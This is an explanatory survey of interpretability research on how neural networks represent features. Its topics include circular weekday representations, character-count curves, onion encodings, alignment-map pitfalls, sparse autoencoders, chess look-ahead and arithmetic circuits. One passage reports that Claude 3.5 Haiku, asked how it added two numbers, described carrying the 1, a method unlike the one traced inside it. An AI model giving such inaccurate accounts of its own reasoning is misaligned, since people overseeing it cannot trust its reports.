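Training a linear probe for one feature requires only the weak version, and only for that feature. Distributed alignment search requires the feature to lie in a linear subspace, which can have several dimensions. Sparse autoencoders rewrite activations as sums of single directions, so anyone trying to explain a whole model by cataloguing these directions is relying on the strong version. Anyone who concludes that a network doesn't represent a feature because linear methods failed to find it is also relying on the strong version.

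### Days of the week in a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. A place's location may seem to need two, but a model could store latitude and longitude as separate features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting it can split it into parts that are statistically independent or, roughly, never active together. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found that the days of the week lie in order around a circle, as do the months, and they argue that these circles are irreducible.

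To see why single directions describe a circle badly, put Monday at 0° and each following day 51.4° further round:

| Day | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal coordinate, 0.62, so that coordinate alone can't distinguish them. Any rule for adding a day also needs both coordinates, because Tuesday's 0.62 should become −0.22 while Sunday's should become 1.00. With both coordinates, adding $n$ days to any day is a rotation by $n \times 51.4°$.

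A model could instead use seven unrelated directions, one for each day. This removes the ambiguity but also the order, so the model would need to store 49 separate facts to add one to seven days to any day of the week. Adding one to twelve months to any month would require 144.

Engels and colleagues tested models on all 49 weekday sums and all 144 month sums, with prompts like "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B got 29 weekday and 143 month questions right, Mistral 7B got 31 and 125, and GPT-2 got only 8 and 10. GPT-2 has the circles too, so having them is not enough for a model to do this arithmetic.

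For the two larger models, the team trained a linear map from the activation at the day's token to a point on the circle. They then moved the point to a different day and replaced everything outside the plane of the circle with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the whole layer. So the plane encodes the day, but this doesn't show that the models add by rotating. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites research from the same year concluding that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

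### Seven states or a continuous ring

Gupta and colleagues also question whether the points between two days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" does, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but of at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases that have nothing to do with time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

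The shift also had almost no effect on the time the model predicted. In sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

When Gupta and colleagues moved an early activation around the circle in equal steps, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Prompts that expressed uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved the activation towards the centre of the circle instead of along the arc between the two days. They conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle. They concede that the step-like response comes partly from the seven weekday tokens in the model's vocabulary, and that a concept with only seven values is likely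 to have discrete states.

The days of the week don't fill the whole circle, which weakens the case that they form an irreducible feature. By Engels and colleagues' measure, a circle is harder to reduce if its values fill all of it. But representing the days as seven unrelated directions would still leave out their order.

### Counting characters along a curve

To predict where a line breaks in fixed-width text, a model has to track the number of characters in the line, although it receives tokens and not characters. This number can take many more values than the day of the week. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks it in text wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

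An accurate linear probe is weak evidence that a feature is one-dimensional. A linear probe on an early layer predicted the character count almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.985$), but the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions were needed to capture 95% of its variance. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

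If the model stored 150 values along a single direction, either the gaps between neighbouring values would be tiny or the largest values would be enormous. Normalisation would make this worse by removing differences in vector length.

It would also make comparisons difficult. An attention head has to detect that the current count $i$ is just below the line width $k$. If the model stored each number along a single direction, the dot product of query and key would be proportional to $i \times k$, which keeps growing as $i$ grows and has no peak near the end of the line. Suppose instead that both numbers lie on a circle, at 2° per character. A head can rotate one of them by 10° before comparing them, which gives

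$$\text{score} = \cos\big(2° \times (i - k + 5)\big)$$

When one curve is rotated onto the other with a suitable offset, the dot product between the character count and the line width is largest five characters before the end of the line, whatever the width. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, on which neighbouring counts, 2° apart, would be hard to tell apart ($\cos 2° = 0.9994$). The model also combines several heads with different offsets to estimate the distance more precisely.

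The curve can also be described by ten features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, each active over a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65. These features reconstruct the curve well, but they break one rotation into many small interactions, a drawback that Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". The features still gave the team a starting point for its analysis. It had first tried probing and patching without them and made little progress, because it was probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

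Later research supports parts of this account in other models. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a small transformer as it learns to break lines. Ablating the character-count subspace had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve formed. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports that sparse autoencoders recover similar position features in open models, but that automatically generated labels often fail to describe what the features do.

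### Storing a sequence by magnitude

Circles and curves still lie in linear subspaces, so a looser form of the strong hypothesis that allows features with several dimensions could cover them. Csordás and colleagues found a format that doesn't fit even this looser form. They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a single state vector forward, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. Small networks encoded a token's position in the size of its vector, rather than in a separate subspace for each position as the researchers had expected.

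In a toy version with two tokens, let A be the vector (1, 0) and B the vector (0, 1). The network multiplies the token in the first position by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01, then adds the results, so it stores ABB as (1, 0.11). To read the sequence, it finds the larger coordinate, which gives A, and subtracts (1, 0). The larger coordinate of what remains gives B, and subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0, 0.01), which gives the second B. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation because the network has to peel off each token to reach the next.

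No direction in this toy state holds the second token. Here are the four sequences that end in B:

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| AAB | (1.10, 0.01) |
| ABB | (1.00, 0.11) |
| BAB | (0.10, 1.01) |
| BBB | (0.00, 1.11) |

All four states lie on one straight line, and the second token alternates A, B, A, B along it. A linear probe has only one threshold, so it can't separate the As from the Bs.

To test for onions in the trained networks, the researchers replaced the token at position $j$ by adding a scaled difference of two learned token vectors:

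$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate, and the scale $s_j$ changes mainly exponentially with position. They compared this with versions of distributed alignment search that looked for a subspace for each token or for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The table gives the share of edits after which the network produced the intended sequence:

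| Units in the network | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per token | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The first row is a harder test than the others because it replaces about half of the tokens at once instead of just one. But this difference can't explain the failures on the smallest networks, where the search for pairs failed too. Those networks repeat 95–97% of sequences perfectly, so they must store the tokens somehow. A probe with a hidden layer also failed when it had to predict the whole sequence at once, and only decoders that removed tokens one by one succeeded.

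The smallest networks may use magnitudes because they have only 48 or 64 dimensions. Storing each token in each position along its own direction would require about 300 directions, while the magnitude-based onion representation needs only 30.

In the largest networks, both the linear edit and the onion edit work. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the onion edit is flexible enough to imitate a linear format there, so its success doesn't establish which format the networks use. Onions suit only tasks in which the network reads items back in a fixed order, and the researchers didn't look for them in transformers. The results refute the strong hypothesis as a claim about all neural networks, but they don't show that language models store much information in onions.

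### The price of allowing any map

If some features are non-linear, an obvious remedy is to let distributed alignment search learn a non-linear change of coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show what this costs. In their framework, an alignment map takes the place of the rotation, and its inverse converts the edited coordinates back into an activation. They prove that if the map can be any invertible function, some map gives a perfect match between any algorithm and any network under these assumptions:

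- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each variable of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task that the algorithm solves.

The reason is roughly that the map can act as a lookup table. In the earlier example, a network adds three numbers and supposedly computes $S = a + b$ first. The activation for (1, 2, 3) identifies the input, so a map can label it "$S = 3$, $c = 3$" even if the network never adds $a$ and $b$ separately. When we change $S$ to 9, the inverse map has to return an activation from which the network outputs 12, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. A different map would work equally well for the claim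 that the network computes $b + c$ first.

A perfect map could exist without being learnable, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps to test this. They returned to the task of judging whether two pairs of items are both matching or both mismatched. When they used rotations as the maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer of a small trained network, which suggested that the variables were easiest to locate in earlier layers. When they used an invertible neural network instead, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer and no longer favoured the earlier ones.

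The most flexible map also reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a randomly initialised network. This accuracy was close to 100% for randomly initialised Pythia language models on indirect object identification. These networks can't do the tasks, so they violate the theorem's last assumption, but the maps fit them anyway.

Not every algorithm fitted in practice. An algorithm that begins by copying the first item stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small for this algorithm, so the failure does little to show that the method can rule algorithms out.

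### Ways to restrict the map

The simplest restriction on the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables is to make it linear. In Pythia-410M, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map fitted almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues see this as intuitive support for linear maps but can't justify it formally. Linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so they too may learn part of the task. They would also miss onion representations, which encode information by magnitude rather than direction.

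A researcher could instead allow non-linear maps but penalise complex ones. Researchers had the same debate earlier about probes, since a powerful enough probe can also learn a task by itself. They proposed several penalties but never settled on one.

Tests of generalisation are more promising. The flexible maps worked on new sentences but failed when the sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. A map that had found a real variable for the order of the names should work with any names. The test examples therefore have to differ from the training examples in ways that shouldn't matter to the proposed algorithm. Running the same search on an untrained network is another useful control, because a map that fits the trained and untrained networks equally well is not evidence of anything training produced.

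Csordás and colleagues' experiment suggests that researchers could also derive the map from the mechanism. They chose their formula after noticing that the gates controlling what enters the network's state close gradually as the sequence goes on. The formula is non-linear in the sense that matters here, but it is far too rigid to fit arbitrary data. Without the learned change of scale, its accuracy in the 64-unit networks fell from 87% to 21%. It also did much worse on small networks that don't receive their own outputs as inputs and that store tokens linearly. Researchers therefore have an alternative to linear and arbitrary maps, but they need some idea of the mechanism first.

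### A patch that creates its own route

Linear maps can mislead as well. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how patching a direction can change a model's answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. In their toy network, which copies a number $x$ to its output, three hidden neurons have the values

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x$$

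and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The number travels through $h_3$. The output ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ never varies, although it would affect the output if it did.

Now leave $h_3$ alone and patch only in the plane of the other two neurons, with 1 as the base input and 5 as the source:

| Patched direction | $(h_1, h_2)$ afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0) | 1 |
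| $h_2$ | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 2) | 5 |

Patching either neuron alone does not change the output. But the source and base differ by 4 along $h_1$, so patching along the diagonal adds 2 to each neuron. The change in $h_2$ then raises the output by 4, which is exactly what a researcher would expect to see if the diagonal carried $x$.

Transformers have plenty of room for such directions. The MLP blocks in GPT-2 small have 3,072 neurons that write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activations have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search on the indirect object task to look for a direction that carries the order of the two names. They searched in the MLP block of layer 8, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution, and in the residual stream just after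 it:

| Patched | Reduction in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| Same direction without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| Same direction without the part that later layers ignore | 127.5% |

A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. The residual-stream direction passes the test, while the MLP direction loses most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues also show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights. This could explain Hase and colleagues' observation that ROME can change a fact in layers where tracing finds little sign of it.

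In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about distributed representations. They point out that the test would also reject $h_3$, the correct neuron in the toy network. Removing the part of the $h_3$ direction that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5.

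This calculation depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as the standard patching formula requires, the output is 5. But the diagonal then also gives 5, so it passes too. Neither version of the test can distinguish the right direction from the wrong one in the toy network.

Both teams recognise that the toy network can be described in more than one way. A suitable rotation of its hidden layer makes the diagonal the main route. Makelov and colleagues reply that a similar change of description in a transformer would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream.

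They also disagree about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues consider the evidence weak because patching the MLP direction flipped the answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this signal, so a component that accounts for almost half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely flips the answer on its own.

The −8% seems more informative than either figure. If one direction in the block carries the order of the names in ordinary runs, patching the whole block should also transfer that order, unless something else in the block cancels it. Makelov and colleagues think such cancellation is unlikely to be as common as the directions their method can find. Comparing the effect of patching a direction with that of patching its whole component takes little compute, and a large mismatch is a good reason to distrust the direction.

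### What sparse autoencoders recover

Sparse autoencoders aren't trained to predict a particular answer, but they may still miss the variables the network uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and distinguishes four goals: recovering the true features, producing features people can interpret, identifying computations the model uses, and being useful for a task. Success at one doesn't imply success at the others.

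Researchers can directly check how many true features a design recovers only on artificial data, where those features are known. In one experiment with 128 known features, a common design that keeps a fixed number of features active on each input recovered 98.4% of them when that number was 20 and 23.4% when it was 50. Another design recovered either all of them or 3.9%, depending on whether its settings covered how often the features occurred. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check such settings against.

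Interpretable features are not strong evidence that an autoencoder has recovered what a model learned. In several experiments, autoencoders trained on randomised language models received interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. A feature can also be inactive when its concept is present, because a more specialised feature may absorb part of a broader one. For example, a dog feature might stay inactive on a text about greyhounds if a greyhound feature already covers them.

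Simpler methods often do as well as autoencoders, or better, when the researcher knows what to look for. In a test of controlling which language Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes in, a vector computed from ordinary activations scored 84.5 and one computed from autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, and that difference may explain part of the gap. Some studies report that classifiers built on autoencoder features beat those built on ordinary activations, but Lamsiyah and colleagues note that this advantage shrinks against stronger baselines.

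The best evidence in favour, including the character-count features and the circles, comes from searches in which researchers didn't know what they would find. The penalty on active features encourages an autoencoder to represent a circle with many similar directions, each covering a small arc. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped similar directions and examined each group as a whole. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on their measure of irreducibility.

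In Mistral's layer 8, intervening in the plane found this way worked nearly as well as intervening with a probe trained on the days, with logit differences of −2.01 and −2.58 respectively (lower is better). When the researchers used both in layer 6 without retraining, the autoencoder's plane gave −2.32 and the probe gave 0.03. The plane therefore transferred better to layer 6 than the supervised probe did, but finding it required treating a group of the autoencoder's directions as one feature. The researchers found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

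## Behaviour without an explicit internal representation

The formats described so far, including circles and onions, are all ways of storing information in activations. A system can also act on information that it doesn't store in any such form. In the 1983 essay "Styles of Mental Representation", the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes explicit from tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if it contains a structure that stands for it, such as a sentence or a number in a spreadsheet cell, and has some mechanism for reading that structure. It represents something tacitly if it simply behaves as the information requires. A pocket calculator, for example, can add correctly although no part of it states the rules of addition. (Dennett keeps the word "implicit" for what follows logically from explicit representations. A spreadsheet that lists two people's ages implicitly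 represents who is older.)

Some representation has to be tacit, because requiring all of it to be explicit leads to a regress. Suppose a chess program stores the sentence "A knight moves two squares in one direction and one square at right angles to it". Some part of the program has to read this sentence and work out the legal squares. If that part relied on further written instructions, another part would have to read those, and so on. The chain can end only with a part that does the right thing without reading instructions.

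The regress leaves open how much is tacit. A program could state every rule of chess and leave only the processor's basic operations tacit, or it could state none of the rules. Sometimes the order of steps carries information. If a vending machine reaches the step "release the drink" only after confirming payment, then being at that step carries the information that the customer has paid, even if nothing in the machine's memory records it.

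### From stored rules to neural networks

Applied to neural networks, the distinction leads to an argument against trying to understand a model by listing its features:

- A system can behave as a rule or goal requires without containing anything that states the rule or goal.
- Searches for features look for explicit representations, usually directions in activation space.
- So even a complete list of a network's features could leave out knowledge or goals that shape its behaviour.

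The regress is a serious problem for the strong linear hypothesis when it is combined with the assumption that each direction has one meaning that people can understand. If a network recognises Arabic by activating an "Arabic" feature, something still has to recognise Arabic to activate it. One network might do this by detecting Arabic letters and another by responding to grammar, yet both features would get the same label. The weaker claim that networks compute with directions, whatever those directions mean, is easier to defend.

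The standard illustration is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. AlphaZero might prefer move A to move B because a very deep search gave A the higher expected value. That preference comes from the whole search, and the reasons for it may not be explicitly represented anywhere in the system.

The AlphaZero example is limited evidence of behaviour without an explicit internal representation. The search stores numbers for each move it examines, so the comparison between moves A and B is explicit, and the tree of positions behind those numbers is also available. The program lacks a short reason for the comparison, such as "B loses the bishop". The search also runs outside AlphaZero's neural network, so the example doesn't show what happens inside a network.

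### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine similar to AlphaZero. The network takes in a board and outputs a probability for each legal move, without any external search. The version they used is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It computes a move's logit only from the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

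The team wanted positions that simple rules of thumb wouldn't solve. From 900,000 puzzles, they removed those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. (A "move" here is one player's turn, so the checkmate is the third move.)

For activation patching, the team made a small change to each board that strongly affected Leela's output but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares not involved in the change or in either move, the largest effect averaged 0.55.

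They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting the single attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. A simple probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a randomly initialised network.

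A future move can be explicit in Leela, since a probe can read it and later computation uses it. Jenner and colleagues don't establish whether the procedure that finds the move is explicit, because they don't describe the algorithm. They also chose puzzles on which look-ahead was especially likely.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found effects from the fifth move and weaker ones from the seventh. These effects varied a lot with the type of position. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, as when Black captures the knight above. It also mattered more in puzzles that ended in checkmate. Cruz says the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

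### Which reasons can be read off

A chess player asked to justify a move might mention the follow-up, the opponent's best reply, the pieces that make the move work and the reason for rejecting the alternatives. Researchers have recovered only some of these from the chess network Leela.

It is unclear whether the network explicitly represents the opponent's reply. Cruz's probes could partly decode the reply, but patching the square where it would land had no significant direct effect unless one of the player's own moves also landed there. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter, or that hiding the best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

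*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks both the MLP blocks and the attention of a newer Leela network into sparse features. Its main example is a position in which White's queen can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7, because a white bishop guards h7 and Black's rook doesn't. The network gave the winning move a probability of 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%.

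Some of the reasons were easy to interpret and test. Three features carried information about the bishop's control to h7, and cutting that connection lowered the probability of the winning move to 23.4%. Another feature marked squares that the enemy rook defends. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the probability fell to 9.3%.

Lin and colleagues had less success explaining why the network didn't give the winning move a higher probability. Ablating a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate, raised the move's probability to 90.6%. They conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence. But when they changed two of the features that supposedly connect the pawn to the decision, the probabilities moved by only two to four percentage points. How the pawn feature lowers the move's probability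 is therefore still mostly unknown.

The network may not explicitly compare moves anywhere before its output. Lin and colleagues took the 100 most influential features for each of a position's two leading moves. On average, the two moves shared only 7% of the combined set. Features for one move also affected each other much more than they affected features for the other move. The network may therefore score the moves largely separately before the final softmax compares the scores.

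Cruz's evidence that Leela weighs alternatives would also appear without any internal comparison. In positions with two about equally good moves, patching squares that belonged to one line often raised the probability of the other. Because the probabilities of all moves add up to 1, lowering one move's probability tends to raise the other's.

Other gaps may come from the tools. In a harder position, the network found the right sacrifice, but the traced features didn't explicitly encode how White's knights work together, which a human player would probably mention. The network may represent this tacitly, or the sparse features may have missed it. Lin and colleagues also report features they couldn't interpret at all.

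### A tendency that overrides the solution

Even when a network explicitly represents a solution, that solution may not determine its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's output stage to the activations after each layer, a technique called the logit lens. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved.

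Look-ahead still seemed to work in the forgotten puzzles. The same squares and attention weight mattered, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. But the correct moves were mostly checks and captures, often involving a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced them with a quiet move.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. Nobody knew whether the network represented safety explicitly, so they defined the preference by behaviour. Suppose $c(s)$ scores some aspect of a position $s$, such as the safety of the player's king, and move $m$ leads to position $s_m$. A network that gives move $m$ the probability $\pi(m)$ has the preference

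$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m)\,[c(s_m) - c(s)]$$

For example, if a network gives 70% probability to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that lowers it by 10, its preference for king safety is $14 - 3 = 11$. The scores came from an older version of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. By this measure, late layers shifted from aggressive towards safe play.

The team then used gradients to find a direction in activation space that changes the preference, and shifted the activations in the opposite direction. Giving less weight to the opponent's threats in layer 13 recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the modified network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random directions helped much less.

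This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors. It doesn't show that the network stores the preference along that direction, because the researchers derived the direction from its effect on the output. They say they have no precise account of how the network implements the preference. The preference may be tacit, but they could still measure and weaken it.

### Addition as a bag of heuristics

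Ordinary addition is a useful second test because we can write down the rule a model might have learned. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models use neither a general algorithm nor a memorised table. The study covered four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =", where the answer is a single token.

In Llama3-8B, the arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLP blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer there. Only about 200 neurons were necessary in each of these 16 layers, although the set differed between addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

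Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One, for example, is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Together, such neurons could produce an exact answer. Imagine a subtraction whose answer is 158, where three invented neurons are also active and raise the logits of even numbers, numbers ending in 8, and numbers from 140 to 160. If each of the four neurons adds 1 to the logit of every number in its set, 158 gains 4, while the next-highest numbers, including 148 and 168, gain 3. The correct answer gets the largest increase even though each neuron raises the logits of many numbers. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

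The researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons into types that they had defined by looking at examples. Ablating all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fitted that type from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and did less damage to other problems. For a particular problem, ablating neurons of the types it fitted also did much more damage than ablating the same number of neurons of other types.

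### Addition as rotation on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and in Llama3.1-8B. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In all three models, they could approximate the activation for a number $a$ by a linear map of nine quantities: $a$ itself, and

$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

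A line combined with one circle gives a helix, so they call this a generalised helix. To test the helix in GPT-J, they patched the fitted version into a run with a different first number. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for its nine largest principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

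They propose that the model then rotates one helix by the other to get the helix for $a+b$, as in the "clock" algorithm for modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9–14 bring both helices to the last token, MLP blocks 14–18 build the helix for the sum, and blocks 19–27 turn it into an answer. When they replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the accuracy it had with those neurons' real inputs.

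However, rotation requires products such as $\cos a \cos b$, and Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate this key computation in the model. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama3.1-8B, and they accept that a model may combine the clock with other methods.

### Addition by a rough and an exact path

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum at roughly 92. Another uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the 1.

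This way of adding doesn't need an explicit carry. As long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the estimate and the last digit together determine the answer. If other models add in a similar way, this might explain why Mueller and colleagues found only faint signs of a carry in Llama-3.1 and none in Gemma-2. The carry would be implicit in Dennett's sense, because it follows from the digits and the answer even though no part of the network stores it.

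### Whether the three accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears if we ask what one neuron on the helix would look like to someone classifying heuristics. Suppose a neuron's input is $\cos(2\pi(s-95)/T)$, where $s$ is the sum, and count the neuron as active when this is above 0.9:

| Period $T$ | Sums that activate the neuron | Label as a heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | All odd sums | The result is odd |
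| 5 | 90, 95, 100 and so on | The result is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 85, 95, 105 and so on | The result ends in 5 |
| 100 | 88–102, 188–202 | The result is in a certain range |

A wave with a short period looks like a rule about a number's last digit, and one with a long period looks like a rule about its size. The rough path in Haiku resembles the long wave and the exact path the short ones, but nobody has shown that Haiku uses a helix.

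*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article from the interpretability company Goodfire, supports this reading. It describes an "addition module" in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, where groups of neurons work in parallel to compute the sum's remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and so on. For 6 + 8, one group computes the remainder after division by 5, which is 4, and another computes the last digit, also 4. The model uses the same neurons for questions about months. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 to 8 and converts 14 to February. Goodfire tested this by moving the module's output around the circles, which changed the month the model named. But the intervention enlarged the circles to many times their natural size, so it is weaker evidence about ordinary runs.

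If the neurons are the same, calling them a bag of heuristics is misleading, because a few periods generate most of the patterns and the module serves several tasks. But it would also be premature to say they implement a clock algorithm. The three accounts largely agree on what the model represents before and after the addition, but how it gets from one to the other is still an open question. To find the last digit of a sum, a network could memorise all 100 pairs of digits, such as 6 and 9 giving 5, or it could rotate a circle, which would work for any pair. Both methods can produce the same waves in later neurons.

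The accounts also differ in scope. The helix did worse than ordinary principal components on integer division and on multiplying by 1.5, so Nikankin and colleagues' broader collection may include patterns that the helix misses. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that general mechanisms in language models exist alongside narrow heuristics rather than replacing them, and addition fits this view well.

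Longer sums probably need another mechanism, because a model that writes an answer in several tokens has to write the leading digits first. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) finds that models use a heuristic that looks only one digit ahead. In 147 + 256, the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 9, so whether the answer starts with 3 or 4 depends on the units, which are two digits ahead. With two random numbers, the next column leaves the carry uncertain 10% of the time, when its digits add up to 9. With three numbers, this happens 20% of the time, because sums of 8, 9, 18 and 19 all leave the carry uncertain. The paper finds that the heuristic works fairly well for two numbers and fails for more.

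### Tacit rules can have circuits

A disposition can have a circuit even if the network doesn't represent it explicitly. No part of an induction head encodes the rule "continue the sequence as before" as a statement, yet we can explain step by step how the head follows it. Similarly, Leela's chess network contains attention heads whose patterns match the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads without finding or needing an explicit statement of how knights move. The argument from tacit representation is therefore much weaker against explanations that trace circuits than against explanations that list features.

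The reply is weaker when the disposition belongs to the whole system. A circuit that includes most of the network, or a search tree with millions of positions, is an accurate account of why the system chose a move, but nobody can use it to predict the next choice.

Whether a model represents something tacitly also depends on where we look, so we have to specify both the thing and the part of the model that would have to read it. In Leela, the input for each square includes a list of the other squares that some piece could reach from it in one move. The designers therefore made part of the geometry of chess explicit, but the knight's particular way of moving is tacit in the weights of certain heads. Similarly, the sum of two numbers seems to be explicit in GPT-J's later layers, but the rule for adding them isn't.

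A search for a feature may fail because the information is tacit, because it is explicit in a format that the method can't read, or because the researcher found it without recognising it.

Even a complete list of heuristics might not amount to understanding. Nikankin and colleagues labelled almost all of the important neurons in a model. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but the matching neurons on the failed problems gave slightly less total support to the right answer. Counting matching neurons is therefore not enough to predict an error. A researcher has to add up their contributions, which is close to running the model.

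### Looking inside a model for a goal

A bacterium behaves much as if it were trying to leave many descendants, although nothing in it represents descendants. A model could likewise pursue a goal through many separate habits that all favour one outcome. Failing to find a feature for that goal would then be weak evidence that the model doesn't have the goal.

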